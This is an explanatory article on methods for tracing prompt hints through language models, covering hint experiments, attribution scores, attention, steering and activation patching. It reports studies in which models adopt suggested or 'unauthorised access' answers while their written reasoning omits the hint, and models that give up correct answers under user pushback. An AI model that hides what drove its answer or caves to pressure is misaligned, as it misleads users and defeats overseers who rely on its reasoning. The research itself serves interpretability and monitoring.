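# Tracing a hint into a language model's answer: attribution, activation patching and attribution graphs

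## What hint experiments show and what they leave open

A language model often changes its answer when the prompt contains a hint, which is text that points to a particular answer, such as a user's opinion, a remark about what an expert thinks, or a tag in the question's formatting. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning often supports the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. Tracing a hint means examining the model's internal computation to find out whether and how the hint produced the answer. Researchers do this with scores that estimate how much each word of the prompt contributed, interventions that replace or delete parts of the computation, and graphs that map the computation behind a single word of output. All of this work starts from an experiment that doesn't require access to the model's internals.

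### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software running the model picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first encodes the token at each position as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors (Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, has 32 layers). Each layer computes updates from the vectors and adds them to the vectors rather than replacing them. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream.

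Each layer contains feed-forward networks, which work on one position at a time, and attention heads, which move information between positions. A head gives each earlier position a weight and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the residual stream at the current position. In a standard transformer, only attention heads move information between positions. So if a remark in the prompt affects an answer many tokens later, attention heads must have carried its influence forward, perhaps through intermediate positions.

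After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives that token's probability. The difference between two tokens' logits therefore equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it compares two answers in a single number. If the logit for "D" exceeds the logit for "B" by 3, the model is about 20 times as likely to write "D" as "B" (e³ ≈ 20).

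A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, and developers train reasoning models to write long ones. It consists of ordinary tokens, which the model takes as input at every later step, so it can shape the answer. But the attention heads can still access the prompt, including the hint, so the answer doesn't have to depend on the chain's content. A chain of thought is faithful if it correctly represents what produced the answer.

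### The same question with and without the hint

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. In the unhinted run, a model answers a four-option science question correctly by picking (D) Helium. In the hinted run, the experimenters add a remark from the user, "I believe the answer is (B)", and the model picks (B) Hydrogen. The rest of the prompt stays the same, so the remark is the likely cause of the change.

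In this version the model writes no chain of thought. Both prompts end with a partial reply that stops just before the answer letter, so the next token is the answer and a single logit difference measures the effect. In studies of written reasoning, the model reasons at length before answering, and the researchers compare the final answers.

A pair of runs, one with the hint and one without, can have three main outcomes. The model may switch to the suggested answer, as in the helium case, or keep its original answer. Or both runs may give the suggested answer, in which case the match doesn't show whether the hint had any effect. Occasionally the answer changes to a third option, which most studies set aside. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) states the usual counting rule that a hint influenced the model if and only if the hinted answer differs from the unhinted one and equals the suggested one.

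Experimenters choose their questions to exclude the third outcome. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) draws the suggested answer at random from the options that the model did not pick without a hint. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, goes further by putting wrong hints on questions that the model answers correctly without help, and by making the questions open-ended so that the model is unlikely to guess the suggested answer. Correct hints are harder to use because experimenters can only test them on questions that the model got wrong, and a model that erred once will sometimes answer correctly on a second attempt without a hint.

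That last problem is more general, because models usually sample their tokens at random, so one unhinted run can't establish what the model would have answered without the hint. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, address this with repeated runs. For each of three small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4-E2B and SmolLM3-3B, they selected 800 pairs of a question and a suggested answer from MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions. They ran every pair 500 times per condition (200 for SmolLM3), either with no hint or with a sentence saying that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thinks the answer is (X).

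The effect has a simple shape. If p is the probability that the model gives the suggested answer without the hint, its odds are p/(1 − p), and the hint multiplies those odds by a factor:

odds with the hint = e^Δ × odds without the hint

On average, Δ is about the same whether p is 0.1 or 0.9, and the relative probabilities of the other options barely change. These odds are for the final answer after the chain of thought, measured over many complete runs, not the logits of a single token. Hints from the professor move the models most. Hints from the friend and the dog have nearly identical effects and usually sway a model on the same questions, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. In Qwen and Gemma, the odds still rise when the models are told that the hint's source is never right.

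This means that the same Δ can produce any of the three outcomes, depending on how likely the model was to pick the hinted answer without the hint. Suppose Δ is 1.5, so that the hint multiplies the odds by about 4.5. If the model picks Hydrogen in 10% of unhinted runs, the hint raises that to 33%, and a single pair of runs will most likely show resistance. If it starts at 40%, it ends at 75%, which will often show up as a switch. If it starts at 90%, it ends at 98%, and the model looks as though it would have agreed anyway. A hint can therefore have an effect even when the model resists it, and a study that counts only switches measures the hint's strength together with how undecided the model was beforehand. Guo and colleagues worked with very small models, and Δ varies a lot between questions, so the figure should not be carried over to larger systems, but the reason for repeated sampling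 still applies to them.

### How often models mention the hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the experiment in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. For one implicit hint, they gave the model several worked examples with the options reordered so that the right answer was always "(A)", and then asked a new question. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 shifted toward the answers that such patterns favoured, and wrote reasoning that justified those answers but systematically left out the pattern. Across 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

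Neither model had the later kind of training that rewards long reasoning, and for a while such training seemed like it might help. *Inference-Time-Compute: More Faithful?* tested two early reasoning models, QwQ-32b-Preview and Gemini-2.0-flash-thinking-exp, and found that they mentioned the influences on their answers significantly more often than traditional models did.

In April 2025 Anthropic published a less encouraging result. Its researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 a range of hints, some correct and others deliberately wrong. Some were innocuous, such as a statement attributing the answer to a Stanford professor, or made-up metadata containing it. Others stated that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, then gave the answer. The researchers first checked that the models used the hints, then counted how often the chain of thought mentioned using them.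 On average, it did so 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for R1. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

The chains that left the hint out were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Further training on hard mathematics and coding problems raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer suggested by a hint. The models learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of cases and, in most of the settings, mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

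One weakness of these tests, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a chain of thought. On a harder task, the hint's influence might have to pass through the written reasoning, where it would be visible. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* supports this with results from 11 models in six families. The models followed simple hints without acknowledging them at well above the baseline rate, but when the hint required a computation, they did so at close to the baseline rate.

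The percentages have replicated less well. Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download), using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA and six types of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the suggested answer, the share of chains of thought that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. R1's share was 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure.

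Young offers three explanations for the gap. The hints in the new study were more explicit, the hosted copy of R1 may have changed, and the judge applied a broader standard. The judge is another language model that reads each chain and decides whether it acknowledges the hint, and it alone could explain much of the gap. Young also scored the chains with a second method, which accepted any chain containing certain keywords and passed only the doubtful ones to a panel of models. By that method, R1's acknowledgment rate is 94.8%. For hints that cite an expert's opinion, the average rate over all the models is 53.9% with the judge and 97.3% with the second method, on the same chains. Much of this difference must come from the keyword search counting any passing mention of the expert, while the judge had to decide whether the answer relied on the expert's view.

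So neither 25% nor 39% is a property of the model. The experiments still show that models differ greatly, and that some, in a large share of cases, adopt a suggested answer without mentioning the hint. Researchers disagree about whether this omission makes a chain of thought unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that it need not.

Newer commercial models still adopt wrong suggestions, although recent Claude models do so less often than their predecessors. It has become harder to measure whether models mention the hint in their reasoning, because OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini models and the most recent Claude models now show outsiders only a summary of it. The summary may leave out a mention that the full reasoning contains. Young's data suggest how often a mention can be lost between one text and another. By a rough keyword count,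 the 12 open models referred to the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5% of influenced cases and in their final reply to the user in about 28.6%.

### Where behaviour runs out

Hint experiments compare only prompts and outputs, so even a perfect count of switches and mentions would not show what happens inside the model. In the helium case, once repeated runs have ruled out luck, the comparison shows that adding the remark changed the answer, but not which tokens of the remark mattered. The letter "B" might have been enough, or the effect might have needed "I believe", which marks the letter as somebody's opinion. Experimenters can reword the remark to test this, but every rewording is a new prompt and may set off a different computation.

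The comparison also does not identify the components that carried the hint. Some attention heads must have moved information out of the hint, but the answer's text cannot show which ones, or in which layers. To find out, researchers have to examine the model's internals, for example by activation patching, which replaces an internal activation in one run with the activation from another and measures the change in the output.

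The route from the hint to the answer is the hardest thing to see from outside the model. Suppose the model had reasoned in writing before it chose Hydrogen. Attention heads might have copied the suggested letter straight into the answer, with the chain of thought having no effect. The user's remark might instead have gradually biased the written reasoning towards hydrogen, and that reasoning then led to the answer. Or the model might have settled on (B) early and picked its intermediate steps because they led there. All three routes would leave a confident argument for Hydrogen with no mention of the user, so a reader couldn't tell from the text whether the argument led to the answer, as in the second case, or had no effect on it, as in the first.

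A researcher can separate these cases only with the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it), or at least enough access to record and alter the activations during a run. Commercial services do not normally offer that. Anthropic can study Claude's internals because it owns the model, while outside researchers mostly study open-weight models. Chen and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-it, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters each. DeepSeek-R1 is also open, but at 671 billion parameters it is far more expensive to run and analyse, so the models whose internals are best mapped are mostly not the ones whose verbalisation rates are best known.

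## Scoring the hint's words: gradient and attention attribution

For researchers who have a model's weights, token attribution is the least compute-intensive way to find out which words of a hint mattered. It gives each input token a number that estimates its contribution to a chosen output. For the remark "I believe the answer is (B)", these scores could indicate whether most of the influence came from the letter or whether "I believe" contributed as well. Some methods compute the scores from gradients, which describe how the output would respond to small changes in the input. Others use the weights that attention heads give to earlier positions.

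### Choosing the output to explain

A token's score measures its contribution to a number the model computes, and the researcher has to choose that number. In the helium case, the logit difference between "B" and "D" is a better choice than the logit for "B" alone. A remark about the answer might raise the logits of all four letters because it makes an answer letter a likelier next token, and a score for "B" alone would count that as influence towards Hydrogen. Taking the difference cancels any increase the two letters share.

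An answer's probability p is a worse target because it changes with the answer's log odds at the rate p(1 − p). Once the model is 99% sure of (B), this rate is about 0.01, so the gradient of p is close to zero for every token in the prompt, including the ones that made the model so sure.

When the model reasons in writing, the researcher can also choose a token inside the chain of thought, such as "hydrogen" where the reasoning first settles on it. The scores then estimate what led the model to write "hydrogen" there, which may be quite different from what led it to write "B" at the end.

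### Gradients and saturation

In a linear model, the output is a sum of inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient, so each product is exactly that input's contribution. A neural network has no such coefficients, but the gradient is a natural substitute, because it gives the change in the target F per unit of a very small change in each input number. A token enters the network as an embedding, a vector of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on. The method called gradient times input multiplies each of these numbers by its gradient and adds up the products:

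score of a token = Σⱼ xⱼ × ∂F/∂xⱼ

A single backward pass, the same computation that developers use in training, gives the scores for all tokens at once. (Attribution patching, which belongs to the next section, applies the same idea to activations inside the model.)

The gradient only describes small changes around the actual prompt, so it can miss an effect that has levelled off. Let h be the strength of a hint, from 0 for no hint to 1 for the full hint, and let the output be min(1, 2h). The output rises until h reaches 0.5 and then stays at 1. At h = 1 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives the hint a score of 1 × 0 = 0, even though removing the hint would lower the output from 1 to 0. Researchers call this saturation. It is a risk with hints because many are far stronger than they need to be. If a prompt says that a professor picked (B) and that all other options are wrong,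 either half might be enough to make the model answer (B), in which case slightly weakening one of them would change nothing.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to deal with this. The method starts from a baseline input x′, which stands for the absence of the thing to be explained, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and averages the gradients on the way:

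IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

In the example, the baseline is h = 0. The gradient is 2 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so its average is 1. Multiplying by the distance, 1 − 0, gives a score of 1, which equals the change that removing the hint would cause. Software approximates the integral with a sum. With ten points at h = 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, five gradients are 2 and five are 0, so the average is again 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually come within 5% of the true value, though they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

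The scores must also add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output at the actual input and at the baseline. This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Researchers can use it to check their arithmetic, whereas gradient times input has no such check.

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the words. Suppose a hint works only if it has both a credible speaker and a letter, so that the output is the smaller of their two strengths, and the speaker's strength is 3 and the letter's is 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give the letter a score of 1 and the speaker a score of 0, although removing either would reduce the output to zero. An older method from economics, which averages each input's effect over the orders in which the inputs could be added, gives each of them ½. Sundararajan and colleagues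 discuss the same function and admit that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective". So a score near zero for "I believe" would not show that the hint would have worked without those words.

They did argue that integrated gradients are the only method of their general type that treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that counterexamples to the uniqueness claims have since been found, and it proposes four new sets of conditions that single out the method within a class of attribution methods. But a proof of this kind is only as persuasive as its conditions, and someone who thinks the speaker deserves half the credit has a reason to reject at least one.

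### What to compare the hint with

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every embedding is zero. The scores then add up to the difference between the model's output on the actual prompt and its output on a blank one, and much of that difference will come from the question and its options. To isolate the hint, a researcher can use a baseline that changes only the hint's tokens. All the other tokens then score zero, because xⱼ − x′ⱼ is zero for them, and the scores of the hint's tokens add up to the whole difference in output.

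Choosing a replacement for the hint is harder. Deleting the hint would give the true unhinted run, but it would also shorten the prompt, so the tokens would no longer line up with those of the hinted prompt and there would be no straight line between their embeddings.

Zero vectors keep the length the same, but no real text produces them. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, which makes zero the natural limit of unimportance. They tested the idea on text models that predate today's language models. Models such as Llama rescale each vector to a standard size before a layer uses it, so shrinking an embedding hardly changes the input to the first attention heads until the embedding is almost zero. Much of the change can then fall in a tiny stretch of the line near zero, where a sum over evenly spaced points may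 miss it.

A neutral sentence of the same length gives a baseline that is at least a real prompt, although the sentence may have its own effects. Another option is to change only the letter, so that the user believes the answer is (D). The scores then measure the effect of naming (B) rather than (D), which combines the push towards (B) with the loss of a push towards (D). "I believe" also scores exactly zero, because those words are the same in both prompts, even if the letter would have had no effect without them.

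*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) called the choice of baseline an open research question. For hints, I expect no general answer, because each baseline makes a different comparison. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states the baseline.

### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the target score at the output and works backwards, layer by layer, to the tokens. At each unit, it divides the unit's relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 2 and its two inputs supplied three quarters and one quarter of its activation, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. Ideally the total relevance stays the same at every layer, so the tokens' scores add up to the target score.

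Relevance propagation copes with saturation because it works with whole contributions instead of slopes. But its scores can depend on how the network is built as well as on the function it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks that give the same output for every input, and relevance propagation scored the same input differently in each. Integrated gradients give the same scores in both networks, since they depend only on the function. Transformers also need special propagation rules for their attention heads. Researchers have proposed several, so two studies that both report "relevance" may have computed different quantities.

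### Hints that act through the written reasoning

Gradient methods need a smooth path from the hint to the output, and a written chain of thought interrupts it. A tiny change to the hint slightly shifts the probabilities of the next token, but the software almost always picks the same token, and when it picks another, the model's next input changes abruptly. The gradient of this step is therefore zero or undefined. In practice, researchers compute the scores as if the chain of thought were fixed text in the prompt.

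Suppose the user's remark leads the model to write a sentence arguing that hydrogen fits the description best, and the model then answers (B). If we score each word's effect on the final letter, "hydrogen" may get a high score and the remark a score near zero. Integrated gradients have the same problem. They weaken the remark step by step but leave the sentence about hydrogen unchanged, so the remark's scores add up to the effect of removing the remark while keeping the reasoning it produced. That effect can be zero even if the model would never have considered hydrogen without the remark.

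Gradients capture part of the hint's influence through the reasoning. While the model writes, attention heads copy information from the hint into the residual stream at the positions of the reasoning tokens, and gradients pass through those vectors. They miss only the hint's influence on which words the model wrote. A high score at the answer therefore suggests that the hint had some influence beyond the wording of the chain, so gradients can also measure the direct effect, which a later section covers. A low score could mean either that the hint had no influence or that it had already shaped the reasoning.

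Researchers can look for the missing influence by moving the attribution target into the chain of thought, for example to the logit difference between "hydrogen" and "helium" where the model first names an element. This works if one token was decisive, but if the hint slightly shifted hundreds of word choices, no single target will show much of its influence.

### Why a high attention weight is weak evidence

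Attention weights are even easier to obtain, because the model computes them in every run. Each head's weights over the available positions add up to 1. The head multiplies each weight by a value vector computed from the content of that position, and adds only the products to the residual stream. A weight of 0.6 on the hint is therefore not direct evidence of influence, because the hint's contribution also depends on its value vector.

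Suppose a head gives the hint a weight of 0.6 and one of the options a weight of 0.1. At full weight, the hint's value vector would change the logit difference by 0.1 and the option's by 3. The hint then contributes 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the option contributes 0.1 × 3 = 0.30, five times as much with a sixth of the weight. The value effect can also be negative, so that a head that attends strongly to the hint lowers the logit of the suggested answer. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, mentions a correction by Kobayashi and colleagues that accounts for the size of these transformed vectors. This helps, but a vector's size doesn't show which answer it favours.

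A head can also pick up the hint's content while attending mostly to other positions. After a few layers, the vector at an answer option's position may contain information that earlier heads copied from the hint, and a later head can read it there.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the common practice of reading attention weights as explanations. They mainly used BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a text word by word in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if the weights explain the output, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the output.

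The BiLSTM's attention weights agreed only weakly with gradient scores. Their rank correlation, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones, averaged 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. For a much simpler network that processes each word separately and averages the results, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84 across the tasks. The researchers guessed that the correlation was lower for the BiLSTM because it mixes information between words before it computes attention, so a weight on a position no longer belongs to one word.

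Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left everything else alone. In one negative film review, the model had put much of its attention on "waste". They found a very different set of weights, with the emphasis on "was", that left the output at 0.01. Shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. One exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes, where moving the attention elsewhere did change the output for patients who had the disease, probably because a few words are decisive in that task. A hint that names an answer may well resemble this case more than the film review.

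Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but not their second experiment. Jain and Wallace had set the attention weights by hand, separately for each text, whereas a model computes them with parameters it learned together with all the others. Nobody had therefore shown that any trained model would produce the hand-set weights. The network also reduces an average film review in the data, 179 tokens long, to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention offers an explanation, though not necessarily the only one.

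In their own experiments, forcing equal weights on all words barely hurt performance on news articles (the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.964 to 0.960), so they could draw no conclusions about attention from that dataset. They then trained complete models to make the same predictions as the original with attention as different as possible. This worked, though these adversarial weights were less extreme than the ones set by hand. Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, the F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial weights. The adversarial weights did as well as the originals on only one of four datasets. Trained attention therefore contains information about which words matter, even if a model could reach the same predictions without it.

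*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train such adversarial models for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but did not succeed, which suggests that attention is harder to rearrange in some tasks. Serrano and Smith removed words in order of importance to see how soon the model's decision flipped. Attention multiplied by its gradient gave a better order than attention alone, as *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) recounts. This may be because the gradient includes the value effect that the attention weight leaves out, as in the example above.

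Much of the dispute is about what an explanation is for. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, and they grant that the adversarial results should worry anyone who wants faithful explanations from attention alone. Tracing a hint requires a faithful explanation. Both papers studied networks in which a word can also affect the output without attention. In a transformer, a hint can change the answer only if some head attends to it, but there are hundreds of heads, and finding one that attends to the hint shows very little about whether the hint mattered.

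### Heads that attend to a user's disagreement

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) combined attention weights with an intervention. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and then had the user object with words such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The objection suggests the answer is wrong but doesn't name another. Gemma gave up 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama 51.7%.

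To find the components involved, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a component's activations whether the model gives in. The probes were accurate for only a small group of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers. In Gemma, the researchers compared the 32 heads with the most accurate probes to the 32 with the least accurate. While the model wrote its second reply, the first group attended mainly to the user's disagreement and to the model's own phrases for giving in, such as "You are absolutely right". The second group spread its attention more evenly over the dialogue.

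Phrases in which the model gives in, such as an apology, make this harder to interpret. Once the model has written one, a head that attends to it can help a probe predict the reversal even if the head did nothing to cause it. The model can also write such a phrase and still keep its answer. In one example, it apologises for having said, correctly, that Tyrannosaurus rex lived closer in time to humans than to Stegosaurus. It then switches to the wrong answer without the intervention, but repeats the right one with it.

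That intervention, called steering, adds a multiple of the probe's direction to a component's output while the model is writing. Genadi and colleagues measured how often the models still abandoned a correct answer:

| Change to the model | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction added to heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
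| Probe direction added to heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction added to feed-forward layers | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction added to the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering the heads worked best in both models, although in Llama a random direction accounted for 9 of the 27 percentage points. A probe's high accuracy does not guarantee that steering will work. In Gemma, the best feed-forward probe was 97.3% accurate, but steering those layers did not reduce the reversals at all. Steering also helped less on other questions. On MMLU, it lowered Llama's rate from 63.9% to 58.8%, about the same as the instruction to stay truthful.

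The steering experiment gives good evidence that these heads' outputs affect whether the model gives in. The paper suggests that steering works by reducing the heads' attention to the disagreement, but the experiment doesn't show this, because it changes what the heads add to the residual stream and leaves their own attention weights alone. To show that attending to the disagreement is what matters, researchers would have to block that attention specifically. Explaining why the heads attend there requires attribution graphs, which a later section covers. Genadi and colleagues themselves cite the 2019 dispute in their limitations and describe the attention patterns as a "diagnostic correlation", not a full account of the decision.

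### Using attribution to make explanations name the hint

In *Faithfulness Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) feed attribution scores back into the model to change how it explains itself. They run the usual hint experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, keep the cases where the model switches to the suggested answer, and then ask it for its reasons. Because the explanation comes after the answer, written reasoning does not block gradients as it does in other experiments.

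The intervention has two stages. Relevance propagation first scores each token of the question, including the hint, for its contribution to the first token of the model's answer. While the model writes its explanation, the software then adds a multiple of each token's score to the attention weight on that token:

new weight = old weight + α × relevance

It does this at every step, in layers 17 to 19. The researchers chose these layers because Llama's logits for the answer letters begin to rise sharply around layer 17. They set α to 0.06 for Llama and 0.1 for Qwen, the highest values they could use before the text became repetitive.

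For each of four hints they collected 1,000 switched answers to MMLU questions, and another language model judged whether the explanation relied on the hint (it agreed with human reviewers about 93% of the time). An open prompt asked only for the reasons behind the choice, while a direct prompt told the model to list any hint from outside the question. Llama's explanations named the hint at these rates:

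| Hint | Open prompt | Open, with intervention | Direct prompt | Direct, with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford professor | 36.1% | 47.7% | 59.4% | 65.6% |
| Unauthorised access | 8.6% | 15.9% | 48.3% | 62.3% |
| Metadata | 3.0% | 10.0% | 7.2% | 13.4% |
| Code that checks the answer | 2.8% | 10.7% | 24.5% | 25.8% |

Qwen also improved with the open prompt, most for unauthorised access (14.1% to 29.6%) and least for the professor (66.3% to 69.1%). The relative gains are large, but most explanations still leave out the hint. For three of the four hints, asking Llama directly did more than the intervention did with the open prompt. The intervention did better only for metadata.

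In one printed example of a success, the model is asked for the range that contains 153 + 44, and the hint gives 700 to 899, presented as an answer obtained through unauthorised access. Without the intervention, the model writes that the sum is 197 and that 197 lies between 700 and 899. With the intervention, it writes that it got the answer through the system and should have estimated the sum itself.

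Alon and colleagues also varied the speaker. Llama needed 1,327 questions to produce 1,000 switches when the hint came from a Stanford professor and 2,627 when it came from a taxi driver. It therefore followed the taxi driver about 38% of the time, but mentioned him in only 2.3% of its explanations, compared with 21.2% for the professor. The intervention raised the mention rate to 13.0% for the taxi driver and 43.8% for the professor.

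To compare relevance propagation with attention, the researchers replaced the relevance scores with attention rollout on 100 questions per hint. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers into one score per token. With relevance scores, explanations named the professor in 49% of cases and the unauthorised access in 16%. With attention rollout, the figures were 45% and 7%, and without any intervention they were 34% and 4%. Relevance propagation also did better for the other two hints. The samples are small, but the results fit the view that attention weights are a poorer guide to what influenced an answer.

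Computing relevance for the answer letter worked no better than computing it for the first token of the reply. In the printed examples, replies begin with the word "Answer". If that was usually the first token, the first-token scores measured relevance to a word the model would have written whichever option it chose. In that case, the method may work largely because it directs attention to conspicuous text such as a hint, whether or not the scores capture what decided the answer. Adding the same amount of attention to the hint without any attribution would help test this explanation, but the paper reports no such control.

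It also tests only cases where the hint changed the answer, so an explanation that names the hint always counts as correct. The same boost might lead a model to credit a hint that didn't influence its answer. Checking this would require questions where, over repeated runs, the model gives each answer as often with the hint as without it.

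## Replacing the hint's effect inside the model: activation patching and ablation

A gradient predicts how a small change inside the model would affect the output. With activation patching, researchers make the change at full size by copying an activation from one run into another. With ablation, they remove a component's contribution. Because these methods intervene in the computation, they can show that a particular attention head or layer helps turn the hint into the answer.

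### Three runs of the model

In the helium case, where the user's remark moves the answer from (D) to (B), a researcher tests one activation by running the model three times:

1. Run the unhinted prompt and store the activations.
2. Run the hinted prompt and record the logit difference between "D" and "B".
3. Run the hinted prompt again, but overwrite the chosen activation with the stored one. Let the later layers compute as usual, then read the logit difference.

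If the chosen activation is one head's output at the last token, the third run shows how the model would have answered if that head had behaved as though there were no hint. *PatchLens* (2026) describes this as causal mediation analysis, which sets an intermediate variable to the value it would have had under a different input. Researchers repeat the third run for every component they want to test. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, before moving to single heads or neurons.

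A patch also changes everything the model later computes from the activation. A head in layer 10 can affect the answer by adding to the vector that produces the logits, or by changing what a head in layer 20 does, and ordinary patching measures both effects together. Path patching separates these effects by passing the replaced activation to only one later component and leaving the inputs to all others unchanged.

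Written reasoning complicates patching, as it does gradient methods. A patch can change the reasoning text, and the runs then no longer contain the same tokens. A later section covers this case.

### Restoring the original answer or inducing the suggested one

Researchers can patch in either direction. To remove the hint's influence at one place, they put an activation from the unhinted run into the hinted run. If this restores (D), the hinted activation was necessary for (B) on this prompt. They can also put the hinted activation into the unhinted run. If the model then answers (B), even though the prompt contains no hint, that activation was sufficient for (B).

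Heimersheim and Nanda use the same words, "sufficient" and "necessary", to describe effects on the normal answer, (D). If patching the unhinted activation into the hinted run restores (D), the unhinted activation is sufficient to restore it. If patching the hinted activation into the unhinted run changes the answer from (D), the unhinted activation is necessary to maintain it. The two descriptions are compatible, but a claim of necessity or sufficiency is ambiguous unless it names the answer.

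The directions can give different results because components work together in different ways. Suppose one head supplies the letter "B", another supplies the information that the user believes it, and the model answers (B) only if it has both. Removing either contribution from the hinted run then restores (D), but adding only one to the unhinted run doesn't produce (B). Suppose instead that two heads both supply the letter and either is enough. Patching one head in the hinted run then doesn't change the answer, because the other still supplies the letter.

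| How the two heads combine | One unhinted output put into the hinted run | One hinted output put into the unhinted run |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs both | Restores (D) | No change |
| Either is enough | No change | Induces (B) |

When either of two heads is enough to produce the output, patching one may leave the output unchanged even though that head contained the relevant information. *PatchLens* states that an unchanged output means the information was encoded elsewhere, which does not follow in this case. Researchers rarely know in advance how components combine, so they have good reason to patch in both directions.

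### How much of the effect a patch restores

The raw change in the logit difference is hard to compare across questions, because some hints move the model much more than others. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, therefore divide it by the whole difference between the two unpatched runs, and Chen and colleagues do the same in their hint experiments:

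normalised logit difference = (patched − hinted) / (unhinted − hinted)

Suppose the logit for "D" minus the logit for "B" is 4 in the unhinted run, −2 in the hinted run and 1 in the patched run. The result is (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6, so the patch reverses half of the hint's effect. A value of 0 means the patch left the hinted logit difference unchanged, and 1 means it restored the unhinted one.

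In this example the patched model already gives (D) about 2.7 times the probability of (B), so a researcher who looked only at the answer would record a complete restoration. A patch that moved the logit difference from −2 to −0.5 would restore a quarter of the effect, but the answer would still be (B), and they would record no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that all-or-nothing measures can make one contributor among many look decisive because it happened to push the result past the threshold.

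The normalised value exceeds 1 if a patch removes the hint's push towards (B) while other heads still resist the hint, and it is negative if the patch removes some of that resistance. The values for separate components also don't have to add up to 1, so they are not strictly shares of the hint's effect. If the hint barely changed the model's output, the denominator is close to zero and trivial changes look large, which is one reason to study questions where the answer switched.

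For the whole residual stream at the last token, the value has to be 1 after the final layer, because the model computes the logits from that vector alone. Before the first layer, it is 0 if both prompts end in the same token. The hint's influence reaches the last token in the layers where the value rises.

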